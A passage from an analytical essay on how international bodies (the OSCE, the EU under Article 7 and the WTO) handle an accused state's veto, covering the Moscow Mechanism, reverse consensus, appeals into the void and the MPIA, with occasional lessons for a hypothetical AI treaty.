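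The "approximate consensus" that the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly proposed in 1994 would have prevented a single ally of the accused state from blocking a decision. The assembly consists of national legislators and can only make recommendations to governments, which did not take up the idea. Adopting it would have required full consensus, so every state that benefited from its veto would have had to agree to give it up.

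Even this rule might not have been enough against Russia. Its 90% threshold allows five objections, and Russia and the five allies that Liechtenstein lists make six. If all six had objected, the proposal would have fallen one state short. If the members had combined the two ideas by leaving Russia out of the count, they would have needed 51 of the other 56 states and would have had exactly 51.

The proposal's second condition, on funding, has a different effect. If it means that states paying 90% of the budget must agree, any state that pays more than 10% can block a decision alone. On the OSCE's core budget scale in the late 2010s, Russia paid about 6% and its five allies very little, so together they could not have blocked a decision under this condition. The United States, the largest contributor, paid about 11.5% and would have kept the single-state veto that the rule was meant to end.

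### The Moscow Mechanism

The OSCE has one procedure that an accused state and its allies cannot block, the Moscow Mechanism. The CSCE created it in October 1991, a few months before adopting consensus minus one. It covers commitments on human rights and democracy. Schlager defends it on the ground that the host state consented to it in advance. The OSCE's human rights office in Warsaw handles requests to use it and keeps a list of experts whom governments have nominated.

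1. One or more states ask the office to find out whether another state would invite a mission of experts.
2. That state has ten days to set up a mission, with up to three experts from the list.
3. If it does not, or if the mission leaves the matter unresolved, the requesting state can start a mission without its consent, provided that at least five other states support the request. If a state sees a "particularly serious threat" to the commitments, it can go directly to this step with the support of nine others.
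4. The requesting side appoints one expert, called a rapporteur. The accused state may appoint another, and the two then choose a third. If the accused state declines, the first rapporteur can work alone.
5. The rapporteurs establish the facts and write a report. The accused state may comment on it before the report goes to all participating states, which can discuss it in the Permanent Council.

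Six states are therefore enough to start an investigation under the normal procedure, and ten in an urgent case. The state under investigation is supposed to cooperate with the rapporteurs and let them into the country, but nobody can make it do so.

On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, 45 states invoked the mechanism over the war in Ukraine. They used the route that requires an invitation, and Ukraine, where the suspected crimes were taking place, agreed to invite three experts. Russia refused to cooperate, but its consent was not needed. In April the experts reported clear patterns of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces. They also found some violations by Ukraine, particularly in its treatment of prisoners of war, which makes the report harder to dismiss as one-sided.

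A case later that year better tests what the mechanism can do against an unwilling state. In July 2022, 38 states used the urgent route to examine repression inside Russia. Russia appointed no rapporteur, so Angelika Nussberger, a German law professor and former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, worked alone and without visiting the country. Two months later she reported that Russia's laws on protest, the media and "foreign agents" were incompatible with its OSCE commitments. She could do this from abroad largely because the laws were public. Rapporteurs would have much more trouble finding a secret prison or a secret training run.

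The mechanism can also work when the rest of the organisation is in difficulty. In the second half of 2020 the human rights office had no director, because the members could not agree on one. That September, 17 states still started an investigation of Belarus through the office, and the rapporteur delivered a report within about two months. The mechanism would probably also work during a year without a chair.

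But a Moscow Mechanism report presents the findings of its rapporteurs, not of the OSCE. The Permanent Council can discuss the report but can adopt its conclusions only by consensus, so the accused state can block them. The report's authority comes from its evidence and the standing of its writers, and a state that refuses to appoint a rapporteur can complain that its accusers chose the only investigator. Other institutions can still use the report. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, which decides by majority, created its own monitor for human rights in Russia, though it is hard to say how much Nussberger's work contributed to that decision.

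Under the mechanism, independent experts establish the facts, but their conclusions have no official force. Paragraph 16 lets governments take an official decision without any inquiry. Governments could have based a decision under paragraph 16 on a rapporteur's report, but Belarus could still have vetoed the decision.

### Poland and Hungary under Article 7

The European Union has a similar rule and has had a similar experience with it, although its members are far more closely integrated than the OSCE's. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with governments that breach the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. It separates a warning, a finding and a penalty. A four-fifths majority of ministers can warn that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach". National leaders must be unanimous to find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. Only after that finding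 can ministers vote by qualified majority, the EU's normal weighted vote, to suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote.

The accused state does not vote at any of these steps. The treaty calls for unanimity on the finding, but an abstention by another leader does not prevent it, so in practice the rule is close to consensus minus one. Any one of the other 26 leaders can still block the finding by voting against it. The finding is harder to reach than the penalty, which is a little odd. The drafters presumably wanted to protect governments from a political majority, but they set the highest voting threshold for the question of fact.

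The European Commission, the EU's executive, began the procedure against Poland in December 2017 because of changes that had weakened the independence of its courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018, citing threats to the courts, the media and academic freedom, among other things. Hungary challenged the vote, which was 448 to 197 with 48 abstentions. The motion had the required two-thirds of the votes cast only if abstentions did not count, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that they did not.

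By then it was clear that neither case was likely to end in a finding. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had said in January 2016, nearly two years before the Polish case began, that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland. As soon as the Parliament had acted, Poland's foreign ministry promised to vote against sanctions on Hungary. Each government could protect the other as long as both stayed in office.

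In 2016 the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed getting around this by bringing cases against both countries together and barring each from voting on the other. The EU has not tried this, and the treaty may not allow it, because its text excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting and each case would concern a different state.

The promised vetoes do not fully explain why ministers held repeated hearings without voting on a warning. Poland and Hungary could not have blocked one, since it needed the support of only four-fifths of the other governments. Some ministers may have disliked judging another elected government, or feared that their own might be next. Others may have seen little point in a warning when everyone knew that a finding could not follow, in which case the veto over findings also made warnings less likely.

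The Polish case ended because Polish voters replaced their government in October 2023. The new government promised to restore the independence of the courts, and the Commission withdrew its case in May 2024. Hungary lost its Polish ally but soon gained one in Slovakia, whose prime minister, Robert Fico, said beside Orbán in Budapest in January 2024 that he would never agree to punish a country for fighting for its sovereignty. By May 2025 ministers had held eight hearings on Hungary but had still not voted on the warning. National leaders have never found any member in serious and persistent breach.

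### One committed ally

Consensus minus one works only if no other state will block the decision on the accused state's behalf. Russia could count on Belarus, and Poland and Hungary could count on each other. One supporter was enough for each of them, and none needed a formal vote, because other governments rarely press a proposal they expect somebody to block.

Such allies also protect themselves when they protect the accused, so diplomatic pressure is unlikely to change their position. Belarus had helped with the invasion, and Hungary in 2016 had good reason to think that it might soon face accusations like those against Poland. Yugoslavia's friends in 1992, including Russia, had much less at stake.

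This makes the rule weakest where violations are most common, for example if two members of the imagined AI treaty are both training systems above the cap. Excluding both might work in a small council with no other sympathetic state, but Hungary's experience suggests that another ally can appear quickly. If the accused state has a committed ally, the rule works only if a single objection can't block a finding. That means either counting votes or requiring the objectors to assemble a majority, or even a consensus, of their own.

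## How does reverse consensus at the WTO take away the losing state's veto?

Under reverse consensus, a state that loses a WTO dispute can no longer block the panel's report on its own, as it could under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The change made less difference in practice than the rules suggest, because losing states had usually let reports through under GATT.

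### The veto under the GATT

The GATT was a 1947 treaty on tariffs and other trade barriers. Its founders meant it to last only until an International Trade Organization could take over. The US Congress never approved that organisation, so the GATT's members ran the treaty for almost fifty years with very few institutions.

The accused state's veto came from custom rather than the treaty, but it proved just as hard to remove as a written rule. Footer (1997), in *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, points out that Article XXV provided for decisions by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote for each member. But the members rarely voted except to grant waivers or admit new members. By 1953 the chair usually took the sense of the meeting instead. Footer connects the wider spread of consensus to the worry that powerful states will not cooperate if others outvote them.

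Panels also grew out of practice. Zimmermann (2006), in *Negotiating the Review of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, describes how the chair settled the first dispute, over Cuban consular taxes, with a one-word ruling in 1948. The members then used working parties, on which the disputing states sat alongside neutral ones. When the neutral members of one working party upheld a Chilean complaint about an Australian subsidy, Australia lobbied the other governments to reject the report. Others lobbied for it, arguing that governments should not subject such decisions to political review, and it passed. From 1952, panels that excluded the disputing states took over most of this work.

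An accused state could refuse to let the members set up a panel, adopt the panel's report or authorise trade sanctions against it for not complying. A report was not legally binding until the members adopted it. In April 1991, for example, the United States again blocked a panel report against its duties on Canadian pork (SUNS 1991). It had done so since December, arguing that a separate US–Canadian procedure was considering the same issue.

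### How often states used it

The best count of GATT dispute reports is in *GATT disputes*, which the WTO secretariat compiled from the archives in 2018. It lists 316 disputes between 1948 and 1995, which led to 136 reports. The members adopted 96 of the reports, or about 71%, and the accused state blocked 28, or about 21%. Of the other 12, nine never came up for adoption, the members only "took note" of two, and it is unclear whether they adopted the last one. The WTO's online database has since added a dispute and puts the number of unadopted reports at 41, which barely changes the totals.

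Most of the 40 unadopted reports were in cases against the two largest trading powers. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, was the accused party in 19 and the United States in 13. In cases against the EEC, 54% of reports went unadopted, compared with about a third in cases against the United States and 13% (8 of 61) in cases against all other members combined.

Adoption also became much less common in GATT's last years. Members adopted 85 of 109 reports up to 1989, but only 11 of 27 from 1990 to 1995. The rate had also been low in the late 1950s, when they adopted 2 of 11.

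A report could have some effect without being adopted, and adoption did not guarantee success. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) traced the outcomes of 68 rulings that upheld a complaint between 1948 and 1989. The outcome was known in 67 cases, and in 60 of these (90%) the complainant got at least part of what it wanted. The accused state fully removed the offending measure in direct response to the ruling in 37 cases. In another eight the measure disappeared for largely unrelated reasons, and in 15 the complainant got a partial remedy.

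These figures probably overstate how well the GATT procedure worked. Governments withdrew or abandoned 55 of the 207 complaints in the study. In nine of those cases, the study found enough evidence to conclude that the complaint was valid and that the complainant had given up because it did not expect the procedure to work. The study could not count complaints that governments never filed because they had the same doubt.

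One of the seven outright failures was a case Nicaragua won in 1984 against the United States, which had cut Nicaragua's sugar quota during a wider conflict with the Sandinista government. Reverse consensus would have made no difference, because the United States let the members adopt the report and kept the cut in place.

### Why losing states usually gave way

Robert Hudec, an American trade lawyer who served on several panels, argues in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (1999) that the veto mattered little before 1990. Accused governments nearly always cooperated, he writes, because the members broadly agreed that everyone had a right to an impartial hearing. Once the members accepted that a ruling was correct, the losing government felt pressure to comply even if it had vetoed formal adoption. Hudec acknowledges that much of this rests on his own experience and private conversations,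 but the outcomes he and his colleagues collected fit his account fairly well.

Self-interest explains a lot of this restraint. A government that vetoed a ruling against it made it easier for others to veto later rulings in its favour. This mattered to the United States, which brought 93 GATT complaints and faced 91, and to the EEC, which brought 50 and faced 78. Losing a case could also help a minister who wanted to remove a trade barrier but feared the industry that supported it, because the minister could blame the GATT.

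The rush of vetoes in the early 1990s supports this explanation. Hudec suggests that these vetoes were "free" because governments knew a stricter system was coming, so blocking a report no longer damaged a procedure they would need later. In his provisional count, members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 rulings, and six of those 12 were among the final nine. The WTO's later record lists 16 of 27 as unadopted.

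Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, is more critical and describes the system as increasingly dysfunctional in the 1980s. Hudec's own figures show some deterioration as disputes became more sensitive, though he still counts more than 80% of cases as successes at the end of the decade. The veto seems to have been tolerable when members expected to need each other's cooperation again, and to have done the most damage in the disputes that the strongest members cared about most.

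### The bargain of 1986–1994

The United States had wanted a stricter procedure since the 1970s, when it asked for an automatic right to a panel. Other governments warned that panels would then issue many rulings that states would ignore. The argument resumed in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. Japan and the EEC saw dispute settlement mainly as conciliation, while the United States and Canada put more weight on binding legal rulings.

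In 1988 the EEC made an unusually good case for the veto. According to Lamp, it admitted that it might seem illogical for a party to be "both judge and jury in its own case". But a panel report also interprets the treaty, and the EEC thought it equally illogical to deny a state the right to block an interpretation that might create obligations it had never accepted. The imagined AI treaty would have the same problem. A panel that decided whether two merged models counted as one training run would settle the question for the accused state and, in practice, for every other member.

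The defenders of the veto won at first. Trade ministers meeting in Montreal in December 1988 agreed on modest reforms, which the members applied on a trial basis from May 1989. A complainant could now get a panel almost automatically, and panels had to work to a timetable, but the losing state could still block the report. According to Hudec, the prevailing view was that disputes went better when accused governments took part voluntarily.

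A US law changed their minds. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 provided for trade sanctions against countries that the US government itself judged to have broken trade rules or treated American exports unreasonably. In 1988 Congress greatly strengthened it, adding a "Super 301" procedure for market access and a "Special 301" procedure for intellectual property. Other members found this so threatening that they called a special session of the GATT's council to demand a change of policy. The United States replied that the GATT was too slow and weak to protect its interests, and pointed in particular to the loser's veto.

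The other governments then offered to give up the veto if the United States gave up acting alone. Hudec says negotiators agreed on the basic elements within a year of the Montreal decision. Zimmermann says the EEC was still defending consensus in 1989 and 1990, and that negotiators settled the matter only on 19 December 1991. If Zimmermann is right, vetoes before that date were not entirely free, and bargaining tactics may explain some of the obstruction. Governments were also refusing to carry out five reports that members had already adopted, and made compliance depend on the outcome of the round.

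The final deal had several parts:

- The members reversed the consensus rule for setting up panels, adopting reports and authorising retaliation.
- Article 23 of the new agreement on disputes required members to use the WTO's procedures instead of deciding for themselves that another member had broken the rules. The United States did not have to repeal Section 301.
- A new Appellate Body would hear appeals on points of law. According to Lehne (2019), in *Crisis at the WTO*, governments wanted another remedy for badly reasoned reports once they could no longer block them, and some GATT panels had drawn criticism for poor legal work.
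- The members collectively kept the exclusive authority to adopt binding interpretations of the WTO agreements, which was a partial answer to the EEC's objection.
- Ministers were to review the system within four years and decide whether to continue, change or end it.

Hudec doubts that governments had become any more willing to lose. They accepted the risk that a procedure stricter than they could live with would fail some years later, because the alternative was an almost certain breakdown if the United States carried out its new law. The United States, the strongest trading state, wanted the veto gone and could offer something valuable in return. Those conditions would be hard to meet elsewhere.

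### From complaint to retaliation

The Dispute Settlement Understanding, which took effect on 1 January 1995, reverses the usual consensus rule at four points. The accused state can still cause delays at most of them.

| Step | What happens by default | Deadline | What the accused state can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations (Article 4) | The complainant may ask for a panel if talks fail | 60 days after the accused state receives the request, or 20 in urgent cases | Up to 60 days |
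| Setting up a panel (Article 6.1) | The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) sets it up unless there is a consensus not to | The second meeting with the request on the agenda | One meeting |
| Choosing the panellists (Article 8.7) | The WTO's Director-General appoints them if the parties cannot agree | Either party can ask after 20 days; appointment follows within 10 | About a month |
| Adopting the panel report (Article 16.4) | The DSB adopts it unless there is a consensus not to, or a party appeals | 60 days after circulation | Adoption, by appealing |
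| Adopting the appeal report (Article 17.14) | The DSB adopts it unless there is a consensus not to | 30 days after circulation | Nothing |
| Authorising retaliation (Article 22.6) | The DSB authorises it unless there is a consensus not to | 30 days after the time for compliance runs out | About another month, by disputing the amount |

The accused state cannot block a case by refusing to talk. If it does not reply to a request for consultations within 10 days, or begin them within 30, the complainant can request a panel directly. The accused state also cannot hold up the case indefinitely by rejecting every proposed panellist, because panellists can be appointed without its agreement. Without this appointment power, Article 6.1 would achieve little, since a state could let the members set up a panel and then leave it empty.

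The panel is supposed to finish within six months, or nine at most. The DSB must then wait at least 20 days before considering its report. Members with objections must give their reasons in writing at least 10 days before the meeting (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*).

A single party can stop the adoption of a panel report only by appealing, because the Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider the report until the appeal is over. To limit the harm, the drafters gave the Appellate Body no more than 90 days and applied reverse consensus to its reports too. These limits worked only while there was an Appellate Body to hear appeals.

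After adoption, the losing state gets a "reasonable period" to comply. If the parties cannot agree on its length, an arbitrator decides, with 15 months as the guideline. If the losing state has still not complied when the period ends, the two sides negotiate over compensation. After 20 days without a deal, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the losing state's goods. If the losing state argues that the proposed retaliation is too large, the question goes to arbitration, which should end within 60 days of the end of the compliance period. The arbitrators can reduce the amount, and the DSB then authorises what they allow unless there is a consensus against it.

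Removing the veto on retaliation changed the formal rules more than it changed practice. Under the GATT, complainants had rarely asked for permission to retaliate, and the members had granted it only once, to the Netherlands against the United States in the early 1950s. By Hudec's account, the Netherlands never used it.

Even if everyone met the deadlines, a contested case could take more than two and a half years: about three months to get a panel, 12 more to adopt the reports if there was an appeal, 15 for the losing state to comply and two for arbitration. That delay may be acceptable for a tariff, which the state can remove at any time. In the imagined AI treaty, a developer would probably finish the disputed training run well before the council adopted a finding, let alone authorised a penalty.

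### Brazil and Türkiye in November 2026

The DSB meeting on 24 November 2026 showed what an accused state can still do and what the rule leaves to the parties. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarises the discussion.

Brazil asked for a panel on two sets of US duties, 25% on most Brazilian goods and 12.5% that the United States linked to forced labour. Both followed investigations under Section 301, the law that had brought about the bargain. Brazil complained that the duties violated the Dispute Settlement Understanding as well as tariff rules. It was presumably relying on Article 23 and, if so, was asking a panel to hold the United States to its side of that bargain.

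The United States said it could not agree to the panel Brazil had requested. The DSB noted both countries' statements and agreed to return to the matter if Brazil wished. Before 1989, the U.S. refusal could have ended the case. Under Article 6.1, the United States could block the panel only at this meeting, the first with Brazil's request on the agenda. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the United States cannot stop the DSB from setting up the panel.

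This one-meeting delay has some value because, as Zimmermann points out, the parties can use it for more talks, knowing that the complainant will control what happens next. Unlike a veto, the delay has a fixed end, but it would be a serious problem in a dispute where the harm might become irreversible within weeks.

The other case concerned Turkish measures on electric vehicles from China. The panel circulated its report on 28 July, so the normal 60 days for the DSB to act on it ended on 26 September. China and Türkiye were still negotiating and asked for more time, as they had before. The DSB agreed to postpone considering the report until 17 December, almost five months after circulation.

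"Automatic" adoption still depends on someone asking for it. Article 16.4 sets a 60-day limit, but the DSB will extend it when both parties want an extension and no other member objects. Türkiye could not have imposed the delay on China except by appealing. The members as a whole still had no finding, because China, which had brought the complaint, preferred to keep talking.

### Could members ever reject a report?

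WTO members are not known to have ever rejected a report, and Lamp considers rejection virtually impossible. According to Lehne, WTO disputes had produced more than 250 panel reports and about 140 Appellate Body reports by August 2019.

The winner would have to agree to reject the report, and it is hard to see why it would. It might dislike the panel's reasoning, perhaps because the same reasoning would count against it in another dispute, but then it could appeal, or settle with the other side and leave the report off the agenda. Many reports are also mixed, so each party has findings to defend. Even if both parties wanted to reject a report, a third state that liked the panel's interpretation could insist on adoption. In principle, a report could be rejected without the winner's agreement if the winner missed the meeting, since only members who are present count, but this is unlikely.

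The vetoes stopped once the WTO opened, and governments brought more cases. Hudec counted challenges to 98 measures in the first 3.3 years, or about 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year from 1990 to 1993. Greater confidence in the procedure probably contributed, but the increase cannot be credited to reverse consensus alone, because the WTO agreements also added rules on new subjects, including services and intellectual property.

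The rule gives a great deal of control to the complainant, which decides whether to file, request a panel or accept a settlement. Settlements are the preferred outcome under the Dispute Settlement Understanding. They are supposed to comply with WTO rules, and the parties must report them to the DSB, but no official can continue a case after the complainant drops it.

Uruguay tried to change this in the 1960s. It filed complaints against 15 developed countries, listing 562 restrictions on its exports without saying which were illegal, hoping that the GATT's own institutions would take over the prosecution. The panel refused to pursue claims that Uruguay had not argued itself. This gap is tolerable in trade, because an exporter that loses money has a reason to press its government to complain. If a state breached an AI agreement, the danger might be spread across every member, and each might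 prefer that another government bring the complaint.

### What is left for the members to decide

The DSB still debates every report before adopting it. Articles 16.4 and 17.14 protect members' right to state their views, and their objections go into the minutes. These statements can embarrass a government or signal to future panels that an interpretation is unpopular, but, as Lamp stresses, they have no legal effect on the report.

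Members who dislike an interpretation have to take it to a different body, the General Council or the Ministerial Conference, which can adopt a binding interpretation with the support of three-quarters of the membership, though in practice members would look for consensus. Under the GATT, a single state could reject a panel's interpretation, but now it has to propose a better one and persuade most other members to accept it. The WTO's members have never adopted a binding interpretation this way in 30 years.

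Lamp cites Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator in the Uruguay Round, who recalled that his side had deliberately made the power unusable so that developing countries could not use it to rewrite the agreements. The United States later became the harshest critic of the Appellate Body's interpretations, which it had helped make hard to overturn. The EEC's worry of 1988 was well founded, because the accused state could no longer block a finding and governments had no workable way to correct the legal interpretation behind it.

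The DSB also supervises compliance. Six months after the compliance period is set, the case goes on its agenda and stays there until the parties resolve it. The losing state must submit a written progress report before each meeting, and any member can question it. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States was still reporting on a dispute over Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001.

Article 2.4 requires the DSB to decide by ordinary consensus unless the drafters expressly reversed the rule. Appointments to the Appellate Body still need ordinary consensus, so a single government can block them until no members are left to hear appeals.

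## What can a losing state still block at the WTO?

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus. The United States has used that rule to block appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. Because a panel report cannot be adopted while an appeal is pending, a losing state can now block adoption indefinitely by appealing. In practice, this restores the veto that losing states had before 1995.

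The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear each appeal. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes how the United States opposed particular judges well before it began blocking all appointments. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States itself had nominated. In 2014 it opposed a Kenyan nominee, James Gathii. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his opinions, though members later filled his seat. The first Trump administration blocked every appointment as terms ran out. The body fell below three members on 11 December 2019, and its last member left in 2020. The Biden administration continued the block, as has the second Trump administration.

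Panels still issue reports, but if the losing state appeals, the DSB can't adopt the report, supervise compliance or authorise retaliation unless the two sides agree to treat the report as final. If the council in the imagined AI treaty chose its experts by consensus, a state that expected to be accused could use the same tactic to keep the panel empty before anyone filed a complaint.

### Appeals into the void

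Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Pahis, in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them into the void. In three of the 25 disputes, the parties had already bound themselves to an alternative form of appeal, so governments appealed into the void in 18 of the 22 disputes where they could, or about 82%.

| Appellant | Appeals into the void, 2020–2022 | Other party |
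|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | China (3), Canada, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| India | 3 | Australia, Brazil, Guatemala |
| China | 1 | United States |
| European Union | 1 | Russia |
| Indonesia | 1 | European Union |
| Morocco | 1 | Tunisia |
| Pakistan | 1 | United Arab Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Qatar |
| South Korea | 1 | Japan |

The accused state filed 17 of the 18 appeals. China filed the other after losing its complaint about US restrictions on solar panels. Pahis points out that a complainant gains almost nothing by appealing to a body that cannot reverse the report, whereas an accused state that appeals a loss escapes the finding.

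Governments appealed 80% of reports in these years, counting two appeals to arbitrators, compared with about 90% of the last 105 reports before the Appellate Body stopped work. Some of the 18 appellants may have sincerely wanted a review. But the accused state appealed in only two of the five disputes where the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, which suggests that many governments appeal to the Appellate Body because it can no longer hear their case. The sample is small, and governments that agree to arbitration may also be more willing to accept a loss.

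The WTO had counted 32 appeals into the void by April 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*. Two later appeals, one by the EU and one by the United States, bring the total to at least 34, already more than the 28 reports that accused states blocked in almost half a century under the GATT. An appeal probably damages the losing state's reputation less than the old veto did, since the state is exercising a legal right and can say that it is waiting for a ruling.

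The possibility of an appeal also affects cases in which nobody has filed one. In April 2026 India and Taiwan jointly asked the DSB to delay considering a report on Indian technology tariffs while they kept talking. According to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), either party could later ask for adoption under reverse consensus, unless one of them appealed first. The complainant therefore has to bargain knowing that the other side can block the report by appealing if talks fail.

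### Tax credits and stainless steel

On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled for China in a dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate and energy law of 2022. The law gives a bonus tax credit to projects that use enough American-made content. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026), the panel found that the bonus broke three WTO agreements, including the one on subsidies.

The United States appealed in February. At the DSB meeting on 24 February, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. China said it was disappointed by an appeal to a body that could not hear it. The United States replied that the panel had missed an opportunity to address Chinese policies aimed at dominating important industries (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

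The EU's delegate told the meeting that the United States had a right to appeal but that using it amounted to "effectively blocking this dispute", according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Yet the EU also thought the case showed why appeals were needed, because the panel had interpreted a list of exceptions that applies to every member.

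Three months earlier, on 21 November 2025, the EU had itself blocked a panel report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The panel had ruled in October that EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia broke the subsidies agreement. One issue was whether the EU could count support from China as a subsidy to Indonesian exports. The EU argued that the panel's reading would let governments evade the rules by routing subsidies through other countries. The United States agreed. China disagreed, saying that the agreement covers only subsidies a government grants within its own territory.

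The EU said it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to agree to arbitration, and that Indonesia had refused and had appealed an earlier EU win, over raw materials, to the defunct Appellate Body. Indonesia filed its own appeal on 27 November and said it was disappointed that the EU had not offered arbitration in this case. Whichever account is right, the steel report remains blocked. The EU can reasonably argue that it should not be the only side bound by its losses, but any government that has lost a case to a state outside the arbitration system can make the same argument.

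The tax credit case supports Naidu's broader point that governments demanding tighter rules on other countries' subsidies can run prohibited subsidies of their own without serious consequences. Complainants have not given up on panels. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024. That is well below the average of 24 a year in the WTO's first quarter-century, but governments would hardly file at all if they thought unadopted findings were useless.

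### The American complaint

On 24 November 2026 Colombia presented the proposal on Appellate Body appointments for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, about four-fifths of the membership. It failed again because the United States did not support it. According to the WTO, the United States repeated its view that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and cited 56 examples it had identified from 2000 to 2019.

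Under Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings cannot "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in the WTO agreements. The United States treats this limit as a matter of sovereignty because it protects the country from being bound by rules Congress has not approved. The disputed rulings mostly concern subsidies, technical regulations and "trade remedies", the extra duties governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap or harmful to their industries.

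One of the longest disagreements is over "zeroing". Suppose a foreign firm makes two sales in the United States, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above, so that on average it has not undercut its home price. US officials using zeroing would count the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, so they would find dumping and could impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, but the United States maintained that it had never agreed to give it up.

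Hart and Murrill also list procedural complaints. The United States says that the Appellate Body

- missed its 90-day deadline
- let members finish cases after their terms had ended
- reviewed panels' findings of fact
- gave opinions on questions it did not need to settle
- treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent
- declined to make recommendations about measures that had expired during a dispute
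- intruded on the work of other WTO bodies.

Reverse consensus strengthens the complaint that WTO rulings create new obligations, because a government can no longer block a report that it thinks does so. Appointments to the Appellate Body were one of the few decisions that a single dissatisfied government could still block. On this view, blocking them is a crude replacement for a political check that automatic adoption removed.

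Defenders of the Appellate Body answer that the agreements are often vague, and that judges must choose one reading to decide a case. In 2016 all the Appellate Body's living former members wrote to the DSB's chair that a government's disagreement with a ruling did not mean the judges had exceeded their mandate. Heavy workloads explain some of the delays. *Busier than ever* (2018), a working paper on the WTO's caseload, attributes longer proceedings to more complex disputes and a shortage of staff.

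The United States has a good case on some points. The 90-day limit is in the treaty text, and other members shared some of the American concerns. The United States also criticised the judges' conduct in cases it won, so its complaints were not only about losing. In *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, Howse, a law professor who is otherwise fairly relaxed about the crisis, concedes that the Appellate Body ignored a rule requiring some deference to national authorities in anti-dumping cases.

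The blockade is much harder to defend as a remedy. It does not overturn any of the 56 rulings, but it lets the loser of almost any dispute escape a binding ruling, including a state that loses to the United States. Panels have also largely continued to follow the Appellate Body's precedents since it stopped work, according to Howse's review of their reports.

Colombia argues that members are obliged to fill Appellate Body vacancies as they arise, and that reform talks are no reason to stop doing so. The United States replies that restoring the body would bring back the conditions that caused the problems. By April 2026 it was saying that further engagement could not be productive until members had considered whether a reformed system was possible at all. Other governments might concede a great deal to end the blockade, but the United States has not told them what would be enough.

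### Appeals by arbitration

In April 2020, 19 WTO members, counting the EU and its member states as one, announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) so that appeals in disputes among themselves could still be decided. Members promise in advance to send these appeals to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body cannot function. They rely on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration by mutual agreement.

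1. The members choose a standing pool of ten arbitrators by consensus.
2. When a party appeals, three arbitrators from the pool take the case under a system of rotation.
3. They consider only points of law that the parties have raised and that they need to settle to resolve the dispute.
4. They aim to issue an award within 90 days.
5. The parties notify the award to the DSB, which does not have to adopt it. The ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

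Several of these rules directly address American complaints, though the United States has not joined. The EU said in February 2026 that the arrangement covered 58 WTO members and nearly 60% of world trade. Pahis counts 26 participants at the end of 2023, but the EU's figure presumably includes each of its 27 member states separately. Pahis's method would reduce the 58 to about 31, so membership has grown modestly.

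The first appeal under the arrangement concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. To show dumping, an investigator normally compares the export price with the price in the exporter's home market, but Colombia began its investigation using UK prices instead. The panel found that the rules allowed prices from a third country only where "appropriate", and that Colombian officials had not explained why UK prices were appropriate.

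Colombia appealed on 6 October 2022, and the arbitrators issued their award to the parties on 19 December, 74 days later. They gave the rule on deference to national authorities more weight than the Appellate Body had. Howse thinks they handled the rule better and addressed at least one American criticism, while largely keeping to the earlier case law.

The arrangement prevented Colombia from blocking the report, but it could not guarantee that Colombia would comply quickly. In February 2026, more than three years after the award, the EU welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply but said the matter was still unresolved.

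Governments outside the MPIA can agree to arbitration for a single dispute. Türkiye did so with the EU in a case about medicines, and the two sides chose a mix of former Appellate Body members and MPIA arbitrators. Such deals are hard to reach once a dispute has started, because the side that expects to lose has more to gain by blocking the ruling with an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. Agreeing in advance is easier because no government yet knows which side it will be on. But states that expect to lose often, or that don't need to enforce the rulings they win, have less reason to sign.

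### The talks on making panel reports final

A broader solution would be to make panel reports final, so that losing states could not appeal. On 27 October 2026, WTO members held an information session on this option and other ways of settling disputes.

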